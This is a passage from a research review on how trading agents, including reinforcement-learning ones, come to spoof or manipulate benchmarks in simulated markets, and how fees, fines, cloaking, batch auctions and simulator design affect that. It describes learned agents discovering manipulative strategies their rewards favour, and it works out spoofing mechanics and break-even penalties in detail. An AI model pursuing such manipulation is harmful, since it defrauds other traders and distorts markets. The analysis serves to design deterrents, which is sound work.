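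In general, raising the mark by δ for one step scores $q\delta(1-\gamma)$. A less patient agent has a lower γ and so scores more, up to the full $5 when γ is 0. Short-sightedness can therefore strengthen the incentive to manipulate under marked profit, although it removes that incentive under realised profit. If the training session ends before the agent cancels, the agent keeps the whole $5 however patient it is.

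A designer can avoid this by valuing the shares at a price that the agent's own orders can't move. Mizuta's fixed value for leftover shares and the Oxford model's randomly moving mid-price both meet this condition.

Realised profit has a different weakness because it lets the agent postpone its losses. In the earlier worked example, a spoofer who had to buy 700 unwanted shares lost $14 when she resold them. Marked profit would record most of that loss as soon as the price fell. Under realised profit, an agent with a γ of 0.9 that waited ten steps before selling would count the $14 as only $4.88, and so underestimate the main trading risk of spoofing.

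### When the reward depends on a published price

Many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published number calculated from reported prices or actual trades. A trader who holds such contracts can lose money on her trades and still profit overall if those trades move the benchmark in her favour. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) analyses how to calculate a benchmark when the people who supply the data also profit from the result.

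Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated this situation. Their benchmark is the average price of all trades in a session, weighted by volume. They chose it because Duffie and Dworczak had found that kind of average fairly robust. The manipulator's total reward is

$$\text{trading surplus} + \psi\beta$$

where β is the benchmark and ψ is the number of units the manipulator holds outside the market, either 40 or −40. With 40 it wants a high benchmark, and with −40 a low one.

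A short calculation shows when this pays. Suppose $N$ single-unit trades determine the benchmark, and the manipulator pays Δ too much on one of them. It loses Δ on the trade, the benchmark rises by Δ/N, and its outside holdings gain ψΔ/N. The change in its reward is

$$\Delta\left(\frac{\psi}{N} - 1\right)$$

which is positive when its outside holdings are larger than the volume of trading behind the benchmark. This is only a rough rule, because the manipulator's orders can also change the prices at which other people trade. Still, the condition is not far-fetched. According to Zhang (2019), the contracts that depend on a benchmark often have a much larger volume than the trades used to calculate it, although a manipulator needs a large share of those contracts herself.

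The simulated market has ten background traders and one manipulator, who exchange a single security worth about 100,000 on average. Each of the eleven arrives about 50 times per session and places a one-unit order each time. A background trader estimates what the unit is worth to it and asks for a random margin of up to 1,000 in its own favour. The manipulator starts from the same rule, then chooses whether to shift its price by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in the direction that helps its outside holdings.

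Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. In every market setting they tried, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500. When trying to raise the benchmark, it therefore always bid at least 1,500 above its estimate of the unit's value.

The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more on the benchmark. The background traders also gained, because the manipulator overpaid them or sold to them too cheaply. People outside the market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contracts lost money. Spoofing needs traders who react to the order book, but none of the background traders here used the book to predict prices. Unlike the traders who read the book in Byrd's market, they could also change their strategies in response to the manipulator, and manipulation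 was still profitable.

Shearer and Rauterberg's 2022 study added manipulators whose strategies came from deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation again reduced the manipulator's trading profit but increased its benchmark profit by more. This is less of a discovery than Byrd's spoofing result, because the reward itself includes the benchmark and so directly rewards the agent for moving it. But a firm could easily write such a reward without meaning any harm, just by rewarding an agent for the value of the firm's whole portfolio and letting it trade in a market that determines part of that value.

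The discount factor should affect the timing of this kind of manipulation. The agent loses money on a bad trade immediately but profits only when the session ends, so with $k$ decisions left, the rough rule becomes $\gamma^k\psi > N$. With a γ of 0.95 and 40 decisions left, it would need outside holdings almost eight times as large as at the close. An agent that discounts future rewards heavily should therefore manipulate mostly near the end of the session, even though this benchmark gives early and late trades equal weight.

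### Charges for messages and trades

Spoofing takes more messages than honest trading, so a charge for each message should discourage it. In the two-step example, bidding first was worth 90 cents and offering honestly was worth about 69. The spoofing plan needs two extra messages, one to place the bid and one to cancel it, so a charge of more than about 11 cents per message would remove its advantage.

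That charge does not grow with the size of the order. If every order in the example were ten times as large, spoofing would have an advantage of about $2.10 for the same two messages, and the break-even charge would be over a dollar. A flat charge deters small spoofers first. It also gives an agent a reason to place one very large misleading order instead of several smaller ones. Byrd's agent paid a small charge for every message, but the charge could hardly matter when spoofing raised its profit by tens of thousands of dollars a day.

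A fee on each share traded, by contrast, doesn't change the gain from spoofing, because a spoofer who wants to sell 100 shares pays the fee on those 100 shares whether she spoofs or not. A pump-and-dump is more sensitive to the fee because it needs extra trades. The trader in the earlier price-impact example made $10 by buying 400 shares and selling 400, so a fee above 1.25 cents a share would have turned that profit into a loss.

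Some fees make spoofing more attractive. Cartea and colleagues' 2020 model of an investor selling Intel shares includes a fee of 0.3 cents a share for market orders and a rebate of 0.2 cents a share for limit orders that fill. With a spread of one cent, a sale by limit order brings in one cent a share more than a sale by market order before fees and rebates, and 1.5 cents more after them. The fee and rebate therefore make a spoof order 50% more valuable when it turns a market sale into a limit sale. If somebody fills the spoof bid and the investor resells the shares by limit order, she collects the rebate on both trades.

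### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose spoofing gains $G$ each time and the authorities catch a spoofer with probability π and fine her $F$. Spoofing pays on average if

$$G > \pi F$$

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues studied this trade-off in a very small model. The trader starts with holdings in two futures contracts in a rising market and wants to own more. Her portfolio is a square on a grid with two rows and three columns. Buying the first contract moves her up, buying the second moves her right, and her target is the top right corner. One square in the middle column is blocked because too few people are selling to fill her order.

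An honest trader who starts in the top left corner has to go around the blocked square. She sells one contract, buys two of the other, then buys back the first, which takes four steps. Spoofing moves the blockage to the bottom row, so a trader who spoofs arrives in two steps.

When every successful move, honest or manipulative, had a cost of 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.95, spoofing was an optimal action in most positions, often tied with an honest one. Only honest actions remained optimal after the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53.

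Readers can check that number by hand. The published reward for reaching the target is 1. If the trader receives it once, her best policy is to do nothing, because each move costs 1 and waiting is free. The published results do fit if she receives 1 at every step from then on, which makes the target worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If spoofing costs $c$, the two routes from the top left corner are worth:

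| Route | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoof once, then buy honestly | −c − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20 | 17.10 − c |
| Four honest steps | −(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) + 0.95⁴ × 20 | 12.58 |

Spoofing is no longer worthwhile when the penalty $c$ exceeds 4.52, so the researchers' 4.53 is almost the smallest penalty that works. The general break-even penalty is $1 + 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3$, which rises from 4.08 when γ is 0.9 to 4.90 when γ is 0.99. Deterring a more patient trader requires a larger penalty because such a trader puts more weight on the later rewards from spoofing.

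The researchers also made manipulation unreliable instead of expensive. When it moved the blockage only 10% of the time, the best direction from the top left corner was the long way round. But spoofing remained optimal in some positions, and they concluded that fines work better than uncertainty. That conclusion depends heavily on ties. In several positions, an honest purchase and a manipulative one cost the same and lead to the same place, so the model counts both as optimal, but even a tiny extra charge would break those ties.

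They applied the same tests to pinging, in which a very fast trader places orders between the best bid and the best ask and cancels them almost immediately to detect large hidden orders. Here the trader cannot see which square is blocked and has to act on imperfect clues. With equal costs, pinging was optimal in all five situations the trader could observe, and honest trading matched it in only one. Raising the cost of pinging to 4.91 eliminated it. This figure is probably higher because the trader doesn't know where the blockage is, which makes honest trading less valuable too.

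A separate simulation used real closing prices of two American stock indices over 92-day periods. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and holding the contracts 5.83%. Spoofing and honest trading had the same standard deviation to six decimal places, which suggests that the spoofing returns were the honest returns plus a fixed amount. If so, the profitability of spoofing was an assumption of the simulation, and the results cannot be evidence for it.

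### A fine for every second of spoofing

The investor in the Intel model has 9,000 shares to sell in five minutes. In simplified form, she maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{final cash} - \phi_q\int Q_u^2\,du - \phi_f \times \text{seconds spent spoofing}\right]$$

where $Q_u$ is the number of lots she still holds at time $u$, $\phi_q$ is her inventory aversion and $\phi_f$ is the expected fine per second. Cartea and colleagues calculated her best strategy at three levels of the fine and simulated each one 10,000 times. These are the averages, in lots of 300 shares:

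| Expected fine per second | Lots sold by limit order | Lots sold by market order | Lots bought through spoof bids | Extra revenue, before the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $3,639 |
| $8.10 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $2,121 |
| $12.00 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |

At $8.10 a second, the trader spoofs less but still earns more than half the extra revenue. At $12, she never spoofs, and her results are identical to an honest investor's.

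The cutoff falls between these two values because the model has the price drift upward when the book is buy-heavy. With the estimated rates, the mid-price rises by about 0.10 cents a second on average. On 9,000 shares, that is worth $9.22 a second, which is between $8.10 and $12. Faster sales and round trips through filled spoof bids add well under a dollar. Spoofing's advantage over waiting is even larger in a sell-heavy book, where the price tends to fall, but she can also avoid the fall by selling immediately.

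The benefit of spoofing therefore grows with the number of shares she holds. With a fine of $8.10 a second, spoofing pays only while she has roughly 26 lots or more. With a fine of $1.35 a second, a few lots are enough. The researchers' map of her best strategy at the lower fine fits this pattern: she spoofs in neutral and sell-heavy books except when she has very few shares left, is close to her maximum holding, or is nearly out of time. A fine that ignores the size of the position would deter small sellers but not large ones.

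The price drift also accounts for about 98% of the extra $3,639 the trader makes when there is no fine, because she sells at prices that keep rising for as long as she keeps the book buy-heavy. Only about $80 comes from replacing market orders with limit orders and reselling the shares she bought through spoof bids. If real traders grew suspicious after a minute, a much smaller fine would deter her.

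The size of the drift is also inconsistent with the published rates, which allow five minutes of spoofing to raise the price by at most 31 cents. In the simulation, the average rise was 52 cents. The extra revenue with no fine should perhaps be nearer $2,200 than $3,639.

An expected fine of twelve dollars a second comes to at most $3,600 over five minutes. If the authorities caught one such episode in a thousand, the fine for that episode would have to be about $3.6 million.

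The model also assumes that the investor places both the spoof bids and the genuine offers. Cartea and colleagues mention cross-spoofing, in which one investor tilts the book and another sells, but do not model it. A firm that rewarded two trading agents on their combined profit could encourage this, because the agent that placed the misleading bids would benefit from the other's sales. Separate rewards would weaken the incentive but might not remove it. García Arenas's two market makers had separate rewards, and one still learned to trade on the tilt that the other produced.

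### Learning from rare fines

The traders in both models know the expected fine from the start and plan around it. A learning agent has to experience a fine before it can respond, so it learns poorly from fines that are heavy but rare.

In the two-step example, spoofing had an advantage of about 21 cents. A fine of $21,200 with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would cancel that advantage on average. But an agent that spoofed 10,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never being fined, in which case its table would show spoofing as the better choice.

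If the fine arrived, the agent would overreact. With a learning rate of 0.5, one fine would push the entry for the large bid down to about −$10,600, and the agent would then avoid the bid except when exploring at random. Each later bid without a fine would halve the error. After sixteen such bids, the entry would again exceed the one for the honest offer, and the agent would go back to spoofing. Charging 22 cents for every spoof would have the same average effect and be far easier for the agent to learn from, provided somebody could recognise each spoof.

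### Which parts have researchers varied?

The evidence is most direct for the effect of penalties. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues changed the cost and reliability of manipulation while keeping the same grid, and Cartea and colleagues changed only the fine in the comparison above. García Arenas changed only inventory aversion. All three studies calculated the trading policies instead of having an agent learn them. In the benchmark study, Shearer and colleagues varied the direction of the outside holdings but always used 40 units, so the smallest stake that makes manipulation worthwhile remains unknown.

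Researchers have varied the rewards of learning agents much less. In the main cases, Tsaknaki and colleagues changed a sign in the reward, Zhou and colleagues removed a cycle bonus, and Byrd rescaled the reward. Byrd compared scaled and unscaled rewards only for an agent that couldn't spoof.

No published study appears to have trained the same spoofing agent in the same market with different discount factors, with different message charges, or with realised profit in one run and marked profit in another. This section's conclusions about those parts of the reward therefore come from arithmetic on small examples. Byrd rewarded his agent only when it sold, while the Oxford model marks shares to the mid-price, and spoofing was profitable in both. But the two markets also have different traders, actions and timing, so comparing them can't show which way of counting profit encourages spoofing more.

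A researcher could test this in Byrd's market by repeating the experiment with several discount factors and both kinds of profit. This would take little computation because the agent's table is small and its training is short. If the arithmetic is right, the agent rewarded for realised profit should stop spoofing as γ approaches 0, while the agent rewarded for marked profit may continue.

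## Which market designs make spoofing profitable to learn?

An agent has no reason to spoof, whatever its reward, unless other traders act on what the order book shows. The ten traders who read the order book in Byrd's experiment never adapted to their losses, so it doesn't show whether sensible traders would keep relying on a book that a spoofer was distorting. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a simulated market to study that question, and they and others have used similar markets to test designs that might make spoofing less profitable.

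### Traders who forecast prices from the book

Wang and Wellman published the first version of the model in 2017 and a longer one, with Christopher Hoang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, in 2021. Either 28 or 65 background traders exchange a security whose value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader arrives about once every 200 time steps and places an order for one unit. Some are zero-intelligence traders, who ignore the book. Others use heuristic belief learning, the rule that Gu and colleagues' book-readers also follow. From recent orders, a buyer estimates the chance that a bid at price $P$ will succeed as

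$$f(P) = \frac{T_{\le P} + A_{\le P}}{T_{\le P} + A_{\le P} + R_{\ge P}}$$

Here $T_{\le P}$ is the number of bids at or below $P$ that traded, $A_{\le P}$ is the number of offers at or below $P$, and $R_{\ge P}$ is the number of bids at or above $P$ that failed. A bid at $P$ would probably have succeeded if a lower bid succeeded, and would probably have failed if a higher bid failed. A buyer who values the unit at $v$ picks the price that maximises $(v-P)f(P)$.

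Suppose a buyer values a unit at 110 and the best bid is 102. Her records show 6 successes and 4 failures for bids at 100, and 7 successes and 3 failures at 102. Her expected gain is 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 at 100 and 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 at 102, so she bids 100. A spoofer then bids for 200 units at 101. Each waiting unit counts as a partial failure that grows to a full failure over 200 steps. After 50 steps, each unit counts as a quarter of a failure, so the spoof order adds 50 failures at every price up to 101. Her estimated chance of success at 100 falls to 6/60, which reduces her expected gain there to 1.0. Her estimate for 102 hasn't changed, so she now bids 102.

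The spoofer in this model follows a fixed program. It keeps a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. The researchers assume that it reacts instantly, so nobody fills the spoof order. This removes the main trading risk of spoofing.

### Do traders stop reading the book?

The researchers used empirical game-theoretic analysis to find which strategies traders would keep using. Each background trader could choose among eleven strategies, seven that ignore the order book and four that use it with different lengths of memory. The researchers simulated many combinations of these strategies thousands of times each and recorded what each strategy earned. The search started with markets in which every background trader used the same strategy and checked whether one trader would earn more by switching. If so, it added the better strategy and repeated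 the check until it found a mix in which no trader would earn more by switching.

Simulating every combination of strategies for 65 traders would take too long, so the researchers approximated the market with a five-player game. The resulting equilibria are stable only against the eleven listed strategies, and a market can have more than one equilibrium.

In most of the markets, some traders read the order book when there was no spoofer. The researchers added a spoofer while holding every trader's strategy fixed. Prices rose in every market that had book-readers, but by no more than a few tens on a price of about 100,000. With 28 traders, the book-readers as a group lost 184 on average and the other traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the book-readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net loss across both groups was less than 1% of the total gains from trade.

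Finally, the background traders could choose their strategies again, knowing that the spoofer was there. These are the results for five of the markets with 65 traders, with a range where there was more than one equilibrium:

| Security's value | Traders' own information about it | Book-readers, no spoofer | Book-readers, with spoofer | Total gains, no spoofer | Total gains, with spoofer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
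| Stable | Accurate | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Moderately volatile | Fair | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Very volatile | Poor | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |
| Very volatile | Accurate | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| Very volatile | Fair | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

In most markets, reading the book remained worthwhile despite the spoofer, because honest orders still carried enough information. This partly answers the objection that Byrd's book-readers never adapt. The largest losses, 5% to 7%, came where traders stopped reading the book entirely. Spoofing no longer fooled anyone in those markets, but everyone lost a useful source of information.

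Wang and Wellman also measured how much a manipulator would earn. Their "exploiter" buys one unit cheaply, waits 1,000 steps and sells it at a higher price, with or without spoofing in between. On average, it made 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without in the smaller market, and 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without in the larger one.

These differences are statistically significant, but a learning agent might miss them. The researchers compared 20,000 pairs of runs that were identical except for the spoofing, and a learning agent has no such pairs. If the exploiter's profit in the smaller market varied by about 200 between sessions, an agent would need roughly 34,000 sessions with spoofing and as many without to detect a difference of 4.3 reliably. In Byrd's market, where spoofing multiplied profits many times over, ten days were enough. Whether an agent learns to spoof therefore depends on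 how large the advantage is compared with the noise.

### Liquidity and the size of the spoof order

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity by changing the market maker in a model derived from the Michigan model. Their market maker posts a ladder of buy orders and a ladder of sell orders around the security's estimated value. They created the nine markets mentioned earlier by changing the distance between the two ladders and the gap between rungs.

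They also searched for the best fixed price at which the spoofer could sell its one genuine unit. These are the best prices, in ticks above the estimated value:

| Distance between the ladders | Rungs 10 ticks apart | Rungs 50 ticks apart | Rungs 100 ticks apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

In the most liquid market (top left), the spoofer did best by selling often at a small profit. In the least liquid market (bottom right), it sold less often at a much higher price, and the traders who read the order book lost far more.

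The market maker protects other traders in two ways. Its sell orders near the true value raise the $A_{\le P}$ term in the book-readers' formula, which makes low bids look more promising again. They also undercut the spoofer's own offer, so the spoofer has to lower its price to trade at all. Honest traders pay nothing for this protection and also benefit from the narrower spread, but it depends on somebody being willing to supply the orders.

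This is the only design feature in this section that researchers have tested with a learning manipulator, and that manipulator could learn only its selling price. It had to place the large bid, so the experiment can't show whether an agent in a liquid market would give up spoofing. Gu and colleagues also don't report what the same seller would have earned without the large bid. In the older Michigan experiment, honest trading accounted for over 90% of the exploiter's profit, so part of the apparent spoofing profit here may also come from honest trading.

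Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that liquidity favours spoofing because the manipulator can complete her trades faster. Both effects can exist, but the Michigan work is better evidence about which is stronger because its model includes the traders whom the spoofer has to mislead. In the Michigan experiments of 2017 and 2021, too, prices rose more with 28 traders than with 65.

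In a deep book, a spoofer also has to place more orders to be convincing. Mizuta (2020), in *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?*, added a spoofer to an artificial stock market and varied the number of orders the spoofer placed. Spoofing became profitable when the spoofer displayed more orders than were already waiting in the book. It also made prices more volatile and the market less efficient.

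A threshold like this makes spoofing harder to learn, because an agent that tries slightly larger bids gains nothing from them until it passes the threshold. Experiments so far have mostly avoided this problem by supplying a very large order. The Michigan spoof order is for 200 units, in books that hold an average of 12 or 30 units on each side.

### Tick size and spread

An exchange can set the tick size, which is also the smallest possible spread. The Oxford model implies that spoofing is optimal over a smaller range of inventory aversion when spreads are narrower, so a smaller tick should discourage spoofing if fill probabilities stay the same.

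Smaller ticks probably wouldn't make spoofing unprofitable to learn. They spread waiting orders over more prices and shorten each queue, so a spoofer needs fewer shares to tilt the volume at the best bid. But fewer genuine orders would stand ahead of the spoof order, so it would be more likely to be filled.

A wide spread can also hurt a spoofer. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a trader who places a small genuine offer and a large misleading bid together, and refuses to keep any shares she buys by accident. Her costs depend on the size and position of both orders, the spread, and the exchange's fees. If she has to sell those shares immediately, she pays to cross the spread, whereas the Oxford market maker can wait and earn part of it.

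A smaller tick would reduce what honest traders pay to trade immediately. It would also give traders who post limit orders less reason to queue, because a competitor could jump ahead by offering a trivially better price. None of these simulations varied the tick size, whether the manipulator was learning or programmed. The Michigan market fixes it at 1, or a thousandth of a percent of the price.

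### Hiding part of the book

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed cloaking, in which an exchange hides the orders at the best few prices on both sides of the book. If the exchange hides one level, traders see the second-best bid and ask but not the best ones, though they still see every completed trade. A spoofer has to place her order further from the best price for anyone to see it, and she no longer knows how many orders are ahead of it.

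The test used 64 background traders and an exploiter that could choose whether to spoof. Wang and Wellman give 95% intervals for the background traders' combined gains, and the table shows the midpoints:

| Market | Levels hidden on each side | Chance that the exploiter spoofs | Background traders' gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable value, poor information | 0 | 100% | 41,793 |
| | 1 | 0% | 41,948 |
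| | 2 | 0% | 41,894 |
| | 4 | 0% or 8% | 41,672 or 41,664 |
| Moderate value swings, fair information | 0 | 100% | 41,753–41,777 |
| | 1 | 0% or 71% | 41,934–42,033 or 41,890 |
| | 2 | 90% | 41,823 |
| | 4 | 0% or 62% | 38,917 or 41,769 |
| Volatile value, accurate information | 0 | 100% | 41,710 |
| | 1 | 0% or 100% | 41,593 or 41,192 |
| | 2 | 100% | 41,211 |
| | 4 | 0% | 39,680 |

When the whole order book was visible, the exploiter always spoofed. Hiding one level of the book, known as cloaking, stopped the spoofing in the stable market and raised the other traders' gains by about 0.4%, barely more than the margin of error. With an open book and no spoofing, those traders would have gained about 42,225, so cloaking recovered only about a third of what they had lost to spoofing. In the volatile market, any amount of cloaking left them worse off, because the orders they could still see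 were often out of date.

The exploiter chose between two ready-made strategies, so this isn't a test of a learning agent. The researchers also programmed a more sophisticated spoofer, which sends small bids at rising prices to locate the hidden orders. Some of its bids traded by accident, and its profit varied erratically with its settings. They concluded that spoofers couldn't easily get around cloaking this way. But when the spoofer could make several attempts per time step, some settings earned more than the exploiter's equilibrium strategy in the same cloaked market, and learning agents find good settings by trial and error.

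Cloaking also hides the most useful information first. When the Michigan group made book-readers ignore a single price level, ignoring the best prices hurt them most, and ignoring a deeper level made little difference. That suggests the reverse design, which the group didn't test, in which an exchange shows only the best prices. A spoofer would have to put her order at the front of the book, where it is most exposed to execution, but traders who need to see the depth of the book would lose that information. The design would also protect against the spoofer in a model by Tao, Day and colleagues, who moves prices through the imbalance over several price levels.

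Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring part of the order book. Wang and Wellman let traders who read the book ignore the second price level, where the spoofer usually put its order. In the stable market's best equilibrium with a spoofer, background traders then earned about 42,120, compared with 41,690 when they couldn't ignore a level and 42,100 when there was no spoofer. A learning spoofer would presumably move its order to another level. But Wang and Wellman found that the spoofer earned less when it placed orders further back, so this defence would probably reduce the reward for spoofing without removing it.

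### Fees on cancellations

Spoofers cancel nearly all of their misleading orders, so several economists have proposed charging for cancellations. As calculated earlier, a flat charge per message hardly affects large spoofers. A fee on each cancelled share works better. In the two-step example, spoofing had an advantage of about 21 cents and required cancelling a bid for 2,700 shares, so a fee of about 0.008 cents per cancelled share would remove the advantage. An agent would also learn from this fee more easily than from a rare fine, because it would pay the fee every time it cancelled.

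Honest market makers would pay the cancellation fee too. Wang and Wellman cite a study which found that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second. At that rate, a market maker cancels 19 orders for each one that fills. If each order is for 100 shares, the fee costs her about 15 cents per filled order, out of the $1 she earns as half of a two-cent spread. If the same large bid could help a spoofer sell 1,000 shares, the fee would have to be ten times as high to deter the spoofer. The market maker would then pay about $1.50 per filled order, which is more than she earns.

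She would then widen her spread or leave, and the liquidity results suggest that this would make the remaining spoofing more profitable. Critics quoted by Wang and Wellman also warn that such fees could slow a market's recovery from a crash. The Michigan researchers discuss the fee but do not simulate it, and no one appears to have published an experiment that tests it on a learning manipulator.

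### Minimum resting times

An exchange could instead require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time. This would limit fast cancellation, the spoofer's main protection against unwanted fills. As the two-step example showed, a small chance of an unwanted fill is enough to make honest trading the better policy, so the rule only has to cause such fills occasionally.

The length of the delay matters a great deal, and a delay of a few milliseconds would probably have no effect. In the Apple data, a bid in a buy-heavy book was about nine times as likely to fill within five seconds as within half a second.

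A resting time could also make spoof orders more convincing. In the Michigan formula, an order has more influence the longer it waits, and real traders might reasonably trust an order more if its owner can't withdraw it.

The closest thing to a test of a resting time is Gu and colleagues' comparison of two programmed spoofers, one fast and one slow. The slow one still made money in every market. Its best selling price was the same as the fast one's or up to 20 ticks lower, and its spoof orders were filled more often, especially in illiquid markets. The comparison is rough because the slow spoofer also updated its genuine offer less often, and because the other traders were not slowed down, whereas a real resting time would apply to everyone. Market makers would then be stuck with old prices when the security's value changed, and they would probably widen their spreads to protect themselves.

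### Batch auctions

Most exchanges match orders continuously, as they arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them all at the end. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, compared the two designs using book-readers and a programmed spoofer modelled on the Michigan ones. The batch market cleared every 10 steps in a session of 2,000. These are the average gains, and the number of spoof units that other traders filled:

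| Traders and value | Ordinary trader, continuous, no spoofer | Spoofer, continuous | Spoofer, batch | Spoof units filled, continuous | Spoof units filled, batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200, less stable | 6,420 | 6,664 | −20,796 | 3.2 | 1,457 |
| 200, more stable | 4,948 | 4,749 | −23,405 | 3.0 | 1,605 |
| 100, less stable | 3,211 | 3,391 | −5,135 | 1.5 | 485 |
| 100, more stable | 2,438 | 2,357 | −3,518 | 1.8 | 571 |

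The spoofer loses heavily in the batch market. It moves its bid when the best bid changes, but traders can't see changes until the batch clears, so its order is often at a stale price and gets filled. When traders could choose whether to spoof, they spoofed 18% to 29% of the time in the continuous markets with 200 traders and never in the batch markets.

The results for continuous markets are less clear than Liu and colleagues suggest. In the two more stable markets, the spoofer earned less than an ordinary trader did when nobody spoofed. They call spoofing profitable because the spoofer earned more than the other traders in the same session. These small differences may be noise, since the study ran only 100 simulations per setting and gives no margins of error.

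Without a spoofer, honest traders achieved 75% to 80% of the possible gains from trade in the batch markets and 62% to 68% in the continuous ones. However, the simulation does not penalize waiting, and the delay would matter to a trader who needs to sell immediately. Spoofing reduced the share of gains achieved by a similar amount in both designs, an average of 15 percentage points in the batch markets and 13 in the continuous ones. Batching still discourages spoofing, because the spoofer loses money.

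A learning agent would quickly abandon this strategy, but it might find a better one. It could bid further below the market. If other traders can see orders while the exchange is collecting them, it could also place a large bid early in the interval and cancel it just before the batch clears. Liu and colleagues tried a random clearing time, which should make last-moment cancellation risky, and the spoofer's losses grew by 5% to 7%. But their spoofer never tried to cancel at the last moment, so they have not yet tested random clearing against the tactic it is best suited to stop.

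## How realistic are the simulated markets?

An agent trained in a simulator learns how the simulator's other traders react to its orders. If those traders react more strongly than real ones would, the agent may learn a spoof that would fail on a real exchange, and if they react too weakly, it may miss one that would work. Researchers build training markets in four main ways, and any of them can produce unrealistic reactions.

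The trader in the first worked example offers 100 shares at 10.02 and then bids for 2,700 at 10.00, which moves the volume imbalance from −0.14 to 0.76. How the market responds to these orders depends on the simulator.

### Replaying recorded orders

The most common method, replay, feeds a day's recorded orders into an order book and lets the agent add its own. The recorded orders don't react to the agent's because the traders who sent them never saw it. A spoof bid for 2,700 shares, for example, attracts no buyers, though recorded sellers may still trade with it. The agent therefore can't learn from replay whether spoofing would work in a real market.

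Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, measured how little a replay of recorded market data reacts to new orders. They kept a buy order for 750 shares at the best bid for five minutes. It accounted for about 60% of all trading in that time, yet the price hardly moved. A series of market buy orders raised the price by using up the waiting sell orders, but the price fell back to its recorded path soon after the buying stopped.

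### Estimating reactions from data

A simulator can instead draw each new event at random, using probabilities estimated from real markets. The Oxford market-making model works this way. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built a more detailed version from two years of data on Intel, Verizon, AT&T and Pfizer shares. They sorted the recorded books by spread and into 21 bands of volume imbalance, then estimated

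$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{state}) = \frac{\text{times this event came next in this state}}{\text{all events in this state}}$$

After the trader places her large bid, this simulator would draw its next event from what usually happened in order books with an imbalance between 0.7 and 0.8. Many of those books were buy-heavy because the sell queue had run short, not because someone had placed a large bid, so the simulator would probably exaggerate the benefit of her bid.

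Noble and colleagues found that adding the total number of waiting shares to the state didn't improve the simulation much. But they judged this on ordinary market activity, which contains few order books like the one a spoofer creates.

The same simulator could also hide an opportunity for spoofing. It calculates imbalance only from orders at the best prices, so a bid for 2,700 shares at 9.99 would leave the imbalance at −0.14. Other traders wouldn't react to the bid unless the bids ahead of it disappeared.

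This simulator makes sell trades more likely after a run of buying, so that prices partly fall back as they do in real markets. With the published settings, twenty quick purchases of two units each would make a sell trade about 2.8 times as likely. This makes spoofing riskier than in the Oxford model, because sellers would follow the buyers whom a spoof bid attracts, and might fill the bid.

### Programming the other traders

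ABIDES, the simulator Byrd used for his spoofing experiment, is agent-based, meaning that the other traders are programs. *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019) describes a system that can run tens of thousands of traders, each with its own delay to the exchange. Its messages follow Nasdaq's formats. ABIDES can also replay historical data, and *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) used it to compare replay with agent-based simulation.

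The exchange in such a simulator can be very realistic, but the traders do only what they were programmed to do. If none of them reads the order book, a spoof bid for 2,700 shares has no effect, even where it would work in a real market. If they all trust every order they see, spoofing looks profitable in the simulator even where it would fail in a real market.

Small programming choices can change how well spoofing works in a simulation. In the Michigan experiments, a waiting order counted as a full failure only after 200 time steps. According to *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019), the ABIDES version of the same trader counts an order as successful if any part of it trades and unsuccessful otherwise. If that includes orders still waiting, a spoof order would have its full effect immediately, and the spoofer could cancel it sooner. But if even one share of the spoof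 order traded, the whole order would count as a success, which would make lower bids look more promising and work against the spoofer.

### Generating orders with a neural network

A generative model learns from recorded orders to produce the next one. Coletta and colleagues studied a model with two neural networks. The first generates an order based on recent market conditions, and the second is trained to distinguish generated orders from real ones. After training, the first network can supply a whole market's orders and respond to the orders an agent places.

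This model reacted too strongly to waiting orders, which moved the price more than market orders did. The 750-share bid that had almost no effect in replay pushed the price up. Coletta and colleagues attribute the overreaction partly to the model's heavy reliance on volume imbalance.

They then wrote a strategy to exploit this. It kept a bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid and a much smaller offer, bought shares as the price rose, and sold them all at the end for a profit. They attribute the rise to the imbalance at the best prices, but the 200-share bid doesn't enter that measure until the bids above it are gone. The model also receives the imbalance over five price levels, and this may be a better explanation because the bid changes it immediately.

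A reinforcement-learning agent found a similar strategy without being shown it. It could observe only its inventory and the spread, and it chose among fifteen ways of placing orders. When it held many shares, it learned to place a large bid two ticks from the best price and an offer five ticks from it. When it owed shares, it placed a large offer, which pushed the price down.

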